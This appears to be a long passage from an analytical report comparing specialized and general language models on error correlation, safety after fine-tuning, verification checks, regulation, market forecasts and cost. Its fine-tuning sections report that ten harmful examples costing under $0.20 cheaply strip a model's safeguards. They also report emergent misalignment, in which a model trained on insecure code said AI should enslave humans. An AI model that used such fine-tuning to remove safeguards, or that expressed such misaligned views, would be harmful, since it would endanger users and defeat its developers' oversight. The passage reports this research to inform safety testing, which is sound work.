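The closest evidence on models with a shared base comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had made them.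 Checking one model's answer against another's may therefore become less useful as models improve.

Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to predict how often a whole group will fail together. In a larger test, Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a few of the official answers may be wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal suspected such errors in many of the medical questions that all their models missed.

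Voting doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 75%. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on all but five questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model had usually chosen the correct answer.

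People's errors seem to overlap less than general models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Shared errors are a reason to fix general models, because buying several products won't reliably catch those errors. But none of these studies tested specialized products built on the same base model. Legal training may make Tenet's errors differ from Kimi K3's, but nobody has measured by how much.

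### What adaptation can break

A developer can also make a general model less safe while adapting it, even with harmless training data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses. After a single pass through the Alpaca data, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

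Adding safety examples to the training data repaired only part of the damage. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples, and was still 22.1% with 1,000. Training on just ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, so someone who wanted to remove the safeguards could do so cheaply.

Those models are old, and Alpaca isn't a medical or legal dataset. *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,800 medical requests that violate the American Medical Association's ethical principles, such as asking how to pressure a patient into unnecessary surgery. Han and colleagues tested models on half of them. Medical models complied more readily than safety-trained general models. Neither the medical models nor their base models had received safety training, so the result shows that developers released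 medical models without adding safeguards, not that medical training removed them. Fine-tuning medical models on examples of refusals made them safer and preserved their medical performance.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a newer comparison. It used 1,100 questions covering dangers such as poisoning, overdose and drug interactions, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer was unsafe.

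| Model | Kind | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, medical fine-tune | Medical | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Aloe Beta 8B | Medical | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | Medical | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | General | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Aloe Beta 7B | Medical | 22.6% |

All three medical versions of Llama were less safe than the general one, but they differed from one another by much more than the safest of them differed from the general model. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter more than whether it trains on medicine. If UltraMedical started from the version of Llama without safety training, its 61.2% partly reflects a lack of safeguards from the start.

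General models also varied in safety. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the questions, and the later GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 4.1%. A product team that upgrades its general model should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if it does no training of its own.

### When bad advice spreads to other subjects

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment, first reported in 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none.

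The effect did not appear when the training answers were secure, or when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a reason such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

Bad professional advice has the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers about health, law or personal finance. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for developers to find in a training set. In a follow-up, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the misalignment rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 0% to 40.7%. The training also made the model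 less reliable, lowering its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Other follow-ups make the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that the original team picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

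Training on wrong advice may affect smaller models more easily than training on insecure code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a large shift in OLMo 3 7B, which gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training. After training on bad career advice, it misbehaved most often on questions about safety and harm, and less often on questions about its worldview or everyday relationships.

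Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would help prevent misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted it, because the Qwen model they tracked kept improving at its task after misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it often did. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier saved version had learned at least 90% of the task and was still aligned. With medical training data, early stopping worked in 67% of cases, but learning the task was harder to separate from becoming misaligned.

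Mixing in ordinary data may also help. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the training data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models trained on bad advice became significantly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that both the misalignment and its reversal may be brittle effects that depend on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment rates depend on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned.

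All these experiments used deliberately wrong advice, usually in every example. They don't show that training on sound medical or legal text causes misconduct, or how many errors in a large dataset would cause it. But they give developers a reason to check the quality of their training answers and to run the same safety tests before and after adaptation. Thomson Reuters published such a comparison, so outsiders can see that Thomson-1.0-Large scored lower than its base model on robustness.

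### Checks around the model

Checks in the surrounding software can catch errors whatever their origin. The Colombian study measured citation errors. Manrique and colleagues had the 15 models write answers without access to any documents, then used GPT-5.4 to check the laws and rulings they cited. It judged 53.2% of the 5,140 citations correct, 45.2% real but wrong for the point being made, and 1.6% nonexistent.

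Software that only checked whether each source existed would have caught about 3% of the bad citations (1.6 / 46.8). Catching the rest requires comparing each source with the claim it is cited for.

GPT-5.4 detected wrong or invented citations fairly well. A legal team verified the citations in a sample of answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a bad one. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms (100% specificity), so the disagreements were all bad citations that it missed, in about 9% of the answers. A law firm could send back the answers GPT-5.4 flags, but couldn't assume the others were free of bad citations. The model also had reference answers written by experts, which a firm wouldn't have for a new question, so it would probably do worse in practice.

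This measures how well a check detects errors, but the study did not test whether using the check would give lawyers better answers. Born and colleagues came closer to testing the effect on answers in their work on medical codes, where retrieval nearly eliminated invented codes but also made the systems miss many correct ones. A hospital or law firm should measure both effects before it adopts a check.

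The best checks don't share the model's errors. A second language model might make the same mistake as the first, while a court database or the official list of medical codes won't, although it can be incomplete. A lookup is therefore more valuable than a second model wherever the answer can be looked up. That leaves AI checkers for questions such as whether a ruling supports an argument.

Li and colleagues tested four external filters that block dangerous requests. The filters prevented some unsafe answers, but they blocked questions crudely and didn't offer safe help instead. A filter that blocks every question about overdoses can also cause harm, because a nurse may need an answer urgently.

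Human review is the hardest of these measures to assess. Reviewers can notice problems that no rubric covers, but the court cases over invented citations show that many lawyers didn't check them or checked them badly. In both clinical studies, physicians also agreed only weakly with one another about individual answers. A final check by one tired reviewer is a poor substitute for better retrieval and a model that declines to answer when the library contains nothing relevant.

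### Independent testing

Many favourable results for specialized models come from the companies that built them, and prompt experiments by Jeong and colleagues showed that ordinary testing choices can make a model look better than it is. Without tests by outsiders, a developer can't easily tell whether its work on the model, training or software achieved anything.

Outside testers increasingly use language models as judges, and these judges share errors with the models they grade. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. This bias was greater for models from the judge's own company.

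Using judges from several companies helps less than it seems. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their combined verdict is worth roughly this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With the correlation of 0.42 from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three judges count as about 1.6 independent votes, and nine count as about 2.1. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study that estimated that a panel of nine frontier judges provides about two independent votes. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate.

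AI judges can still rank models usefully. In the Colombian study, GPT-5.4 ranked the models in nearly the same order as the legal experts did (a rank correlation of 0.88). But it rated only 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the experts rated 41.8% useful. Manrique and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5.4 favoured its own answers, unlike GPT-5.5 in the OpenEvidence study. Testers therefore need human ratings of at least a sample of answers to calibrate the AI judge's scores and check for bias.

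Independent testing also depends on vendors' cooperation, which the Stanford and Vals AI teams did not always get for legal tools. Buyers could change this by requiring vendors to allow outside tests and accept publication of the results. Funding more evaluators would not be enough alone.

### How the law divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act leaves most duties for a general-purpose model with its original developer. A company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a significant change at about a third of the original training compute, according to The Next Web, which expects Tenet to fall well below it. A European law firm using Tenet would then depend on documentation from Moonshot in Beijing for much of what it knows about the model.

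Few specialized models would reach the marker of a third of the original model's training compute. A company that started from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens and further trained all of its weights would need about 5 trillion more tokens to reach it, nearly nine times as many as Bloomberg used to train BloombergGPT from scratch.

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model's safety changes. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples. A compute threshold does spare small companies from documenting a model whose original training they never saw. Also requiring companies that modify a model to report safety results before and after fine-tuning would address the risk with little extra work, since they could run the same tests on both versions.

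The marker covers only the duties for general-purpose models. The Act separately treats AI systems that could endanger people's life or health as high-risk, as Han and colleagues mention. The maker of a medical product can therefore have its own duties even if it never modified the model's weights.

US regulation of clinical software depends on what a product does and who uses it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support or advise health professionals. It must also let those professionals review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A tool that answers doctors' questions and shows its sources may qualify for this exclusion, but one that advises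 patients directly, as Doctorina does, doesn't meet the third condition.

This exclusion leaves much of the responsibility with the doctor. Courts similarly sanction the lawyer who filed an invented citation, whatever tool produced it. Relying on the doctor makes sense if the doctor reviews the evidence, but the physicians who rated OpenEvidence worked too quickly to check many references. Although they were completing a survey rather than treating patients, their speed suggests that displaying sources doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them.

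It seems reasonable to make each party answer for the part it can test. Moonshot can correct a fault in Kimi for everyone who builds on the next version, but it can't foresee every use in a hospital or law firm. Harvey knows what it trained Tenet to do and can compare Tenet with Kimi K3. The seller of a finished product controls the document library and the checks, while the doctor or lawyer knows the particular case. It also seems reasonable to have outsiders test the finished product, because parts that are safe on their own can still be unsafe together.

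These studies don't show how to split a budget between them, because none compares what the same money would achieve in each place. Harvey could run part of that comparison with models it already has. It could give Kimi K3 and Tenet the same legal research tasks, with and without a citation check, and have outside lawyers grade the results blind. Counting the errors in all four combinations would show how much the legal training and the check each reduce errors, and whether the check still helps after the training.

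## What forecasts of specialization got right and wrong

Whether a company should train its own model depends partly on how it expects general models to improve. Forecasts often fail to separate three claims: that specialized models will be more accurate than general ones, that companies will use them more, and that they will cost less for the same quality. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, a bank might send most of its work to a small classifier because it is cheap, even if a general model would make fewer mistakes.

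### Two expectations from 2019

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods able to use more computation had won by a large margin over 70 years of AI research. Researchers who build knowledge of a field into a system do better at first, but their progress stalls, and methods that can use more computation overtake them as it gets cheaper. In chess, a system based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

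Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about which methods win, not how broad the winning system will be. One of its examples, the 1997 chess computer, ran on special hardware and only played chess. BloombergGPT fits the lesson, since its curated data could not make up for GPT-4's much larger training run. The specialized models AlphaFold and WeatherNext also fit, because they learned mainly from large sets of measurements. So the essay gives no reason to expect general models to win at everything.

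Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected more specialization. Advanced AI would grow as a collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translation, and some services would develop new ones. The main argument was that subjects such as organic chemistry and financial management depend little on each other, so people learn them separately and divide the work. Drexler called generality "a challenge, not a default" and expected diminishing returns from covering all of human knowledge with one system.

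OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month after Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* appeared. In a review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, whereas a single general technology could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also noted that developers were adapting general models to particular tasks, and concluded that "generality facilitates specialization." Developers made Tenet, Thomson and GPT-Rosalind by adapting general models.

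*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply to the 2019 report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS), explains the economics with an invented example. If training a model from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks cost only about $1.1 trillion. The reply predicts that specialized models will survive mainly because general ones cost more to run, a forecast about price rather than accuracy.

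As of late 2026, specialized models have often been more accurate than general ones on narrow tasks, such as sorting financial headlines, but not on astronomy problems or most medical exams. In law, the best specialized models have roughly matched the best general ones. The consultancy Gartner's claim that models of the right size, tuned on relevant data, "consistently" outperform large language models is therefore too strong.

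### What would make Gartner's forecasts fail

Gartner has also made some widely publicized forecasts about use. It has published them in several versions:

| Published | Forecast | Deadline | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Companies use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general language models | 2027 | Not given |
| July 2025 | More than half of the generative models companies use are domain-specific | 2027 | 1% in 2024 |
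| October 2025 | The same | 2028 | Not given |
| December 2025 | The same | 2027 | About 1% in 2023 |

Gartner moved the deadline for the second forecast from 2027 to 2028 in its October announcement (2025). *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI* (Gartner, 2025) gives 2027 again, though it may repeat older text. Neither deadline has passed.

In October Gartner defined domain-specific models as language models "trained or fine-tuned on specialized data" for an industry, function or process. This definition is broad enough that a model tuned to sort one company's marketing emails would qualify. The forecast is also based on the number of models, not how much they are used. If a company sends a million requests a day to one general model and a hundred to each of two small tuned classifiers, two-thirds of its models are domain-specific, but they handle only 0.02% of its requests.

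In its April forecast, Gartner (2025) counts "usage volume" but defines specialized models loosely. According to the announcement, companies can customize a general model through retrieval or fine-tuning "to create specialized models". On that reading, a general model that searches a bank's documents is specialized, and the forecast could come true without anyone training a model. The forecast could be read more strictly as being about small models, but Gartner doesn't say how small.

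It is also unclear whether "volume" in the forecast means requests or tokens. The ranking could easily depend on the unit, since a classifier that sorts a million headlines handles a million short requests, while an agent preparing one legal memo may read hundreds of documents.

A clearly falsifiable version of the forecast would be that in 2027, at least 75% of the tokens companies process with language models will go through models whose weights were trained for one field or task. Three times as much use as general models means three-quarters of the total. Retrieval around an unchanged general model would not count.

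### Which models companies use

Little of the available usage data separates general from specialized models, and the best comes from regulators. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that foundation models made up 17% of AI use cases. The other 83%, nearly five times as many, presumably relied on older kinds of machine learning. If those count as small, task-specific models, British finance had already passed the three-to-one ratio that Gartner later forecast, at least by number of use cases.

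Financial firms still have plenty of work for narrow models. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 58% of firms were using or piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk, both of which statistical models have long handled. But the shares were higher for software engineering (75%) and customer support (74%), which suit general language models better.

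*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used Census Bureau data to measure AI use across the US economy between November 2025 and January 2026. In that period, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Workers used it mainly for writing, analysing documents and finding information, all of which a general chatbot can do. The researchers sorted use by function and task, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether people chose general or specialized models.

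Data from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, suggest that a low price alone attracts little use. According to *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 37 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, but was used far more. These figures don't show how cutting one model's price would affect its use, since better models tend to cost more. The data also leave out models that companies run on their own machines, which probably include many small specialized models.

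Gartner's estimates show companies spending far more on general models than on specialized ones, though the gap is narrowing in relative terms. Gartner (2026) expects companies to spend $4.9 billion on specialized generative models in 2026 and $23.4 billion on foundation models. Specialized models would then account for 17% of the combined spending, up from 12% in 2025. Gartner (2025) had put their share at 5% for 2024. It also underestimated spending on specialized models in 2025, forecasting $1.1 billion compared with Gartner's current estimate of $1.6 billion.

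The forecast of three times as much use could still be right despite these amounts, because small models are cheap. For specialized models to get three times the use on that spending, each unit of use would have to cost about a fourteenth as much as a unit of general-model use (3 × 23.4 / 4.9 ≈ 14). That is plausible for a small classifier but much less plausible for a model like Tenet. So Gartner seems to have been right that specialized models would grow quickly, but there isn't enough evidence to say whether companies will use them more than general ones.

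### Cheaper, but rarely as good

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested whether general models could build cheap replacements for themselves. They gave ten models, working as agents, three tasks of 2.6 million to 5.6 million items each: extracting details from product listings, judging how well products matched shoppers' searches, and detecting text written by AI.

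Each agent had ten hours, one graphics card and 5 million tokens, far too few to consider every item separately. It had no correct answers to learn from. It had to build something that needed less compute, such as a small trained model or a program, and run that on all the items.

On the shopping searches, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.609 when it judged a sample of items directly. The score is an average of F1 over four categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Judging all the items this way would have cost an estimated $17,273. The solutions that Opus built scored 0.499 on average, 82% of the direct score, and cost $26, about 1/657 as much.

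At those prices, direct answers cost about two-thirds of a cent each, so $26 would buy roughly 4,000 of them. A shop with 1,000 items to judge should therefore ask Opus directly. A shop with millions might accept the lower score, or pay about $105 for Jev, which scored 0.531 and was built for cheap, repetitive work.

Most of the replacements were clearly worse than the models that built them. In 48 of 60 runs, the replacement scored below the 95% confidence interval for the model's direct answers. In 31 runs, the agent did worse than the better of two small models that the researchers had trained with a fixed script and the same token budget. Skill at a task didn't guarantee skill at building a replacement. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 on product listings, but their replacements scored 0.405 and 0.154.

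A company with labelled examples can sometimes get better answers at a lower price. In FinLoRA, for example, a $15 version of Llama beat GPT-4o on headlines. The forecast of lower cost therefore holds up best of the three, though mainly for narrow tasks that a company repeats many thousands of times.

For longer professional work, the saving may come from the base model rather than specialization. Chen and colleagues report that Thomson-1.0-Large offers close to the best available combination of cost and quality on two legal agent tests. They estimated the running costs of both Thomson and its Qwen base from Alibaba's public prices, so a law firm that switched from Claude Opus 4.8 to the Qwen model without legal training would presumably get much of the same saving. The legal training improved the quality the firm would get for that price.

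### How long a lead lasts

Even a specialized model that starts ahead may not stay there. Suppose that training for a field improves a model as much as *m* months of general progress would, and that the training takes *d* months. If the base model was level with the best general models when training began, those models have already made *d* months of progress by the time the specialized one is ready. The time left before they catch up is:

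lead = *m* − *d*

Chen and colleagues report that their training took three months and bridged "up to seven months" of progress, a lead of up to four months.

Seven is a best case, however. They describe Thomson's base as broadly comparable to the best models of November 2025, and Thomson as better than Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, both from June 2026. But Claude Opus 4.8, also available by June, scored higher overall, so Thomson had not reached the June frontier. If Thomson had only caught up with April's GPT-5.5, *m* would be five and the lead two months.

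The base model may also be out of date before training starts. If it is already *b* months behind the best general models, the lead becomes:

lead = *m* − *d* − *b*

Thomson Reuters published its first benchmark results on 31 July 2026, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026). That was about eight months after November 2025. If the three months of work ended around the publication date, *b* was about five, and the lead was 7 − 3 − 5 = −1 month. This roughly fits the test results: Thomson beat several well-known models but only tied with Opus 4.8 in law.

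Three months is also too short for a newcomer. LawNext traces the project to Thomson Reuters' 2024 purchase of the start-up Safe Sign Technologies, and SiliconANGLE reports that the company spent money on it over two years. Later models can reuse much of that work, so *d* should be far larger for a company's first model than for its second.

The calculation assumes that general progress is steady. If the pace doubled, general models would make what had been seven months of progress in three and a half, and a four-month lead would shrink to two weeks. The calculation also assumes that general progress helps with the task at all. General progress may barely improve predictions of a hospital's insurance denials, for example, so a lead there could last until someone else trained on similar records.

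If a developer repeats the training on a newer base model each time it finishes, a new version arrives every *d* months, and the lead is smallest just before the next release, at *m* − 2*d* − *b*. The last row of the table is hypothetical and assumes that Thomson Reuters could repeat the whole process in one month on a base model only two months behind.

| Case | *m* | *d* | *b* | Lead at release | Lead just before the next version |
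|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures, up-to-date base | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 months | 1 month |
| Smaller gain from training | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 months | −1 month |
| Allowing for the age of Thomson's base | 7 | 3 | 5 | −1 month | −4 months |
| Fast repeat on a newer base | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 months | 3 months |

Repeating the training quickly can therefore turn a brief lead into a lasting one. A month is optimistic, but Thomson's final training run took only three weeks, and Chen and colleagues expect later rounds to go much faster than the first. Harvey's return to training its own models makes sense for the same reason.

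The gain might not stay at seven months. General developers can train on legal work too, which would leave less for a specialist to add. Companies like Harvey and Thomson Reuters also depend on others to keep releasing strong open models. If Moonshot and Alibaba stopped releasing them, *b* would grow every month. OpenAI doesn't depend on other developers in this way because it builds GPT-Rosalind on its own models.
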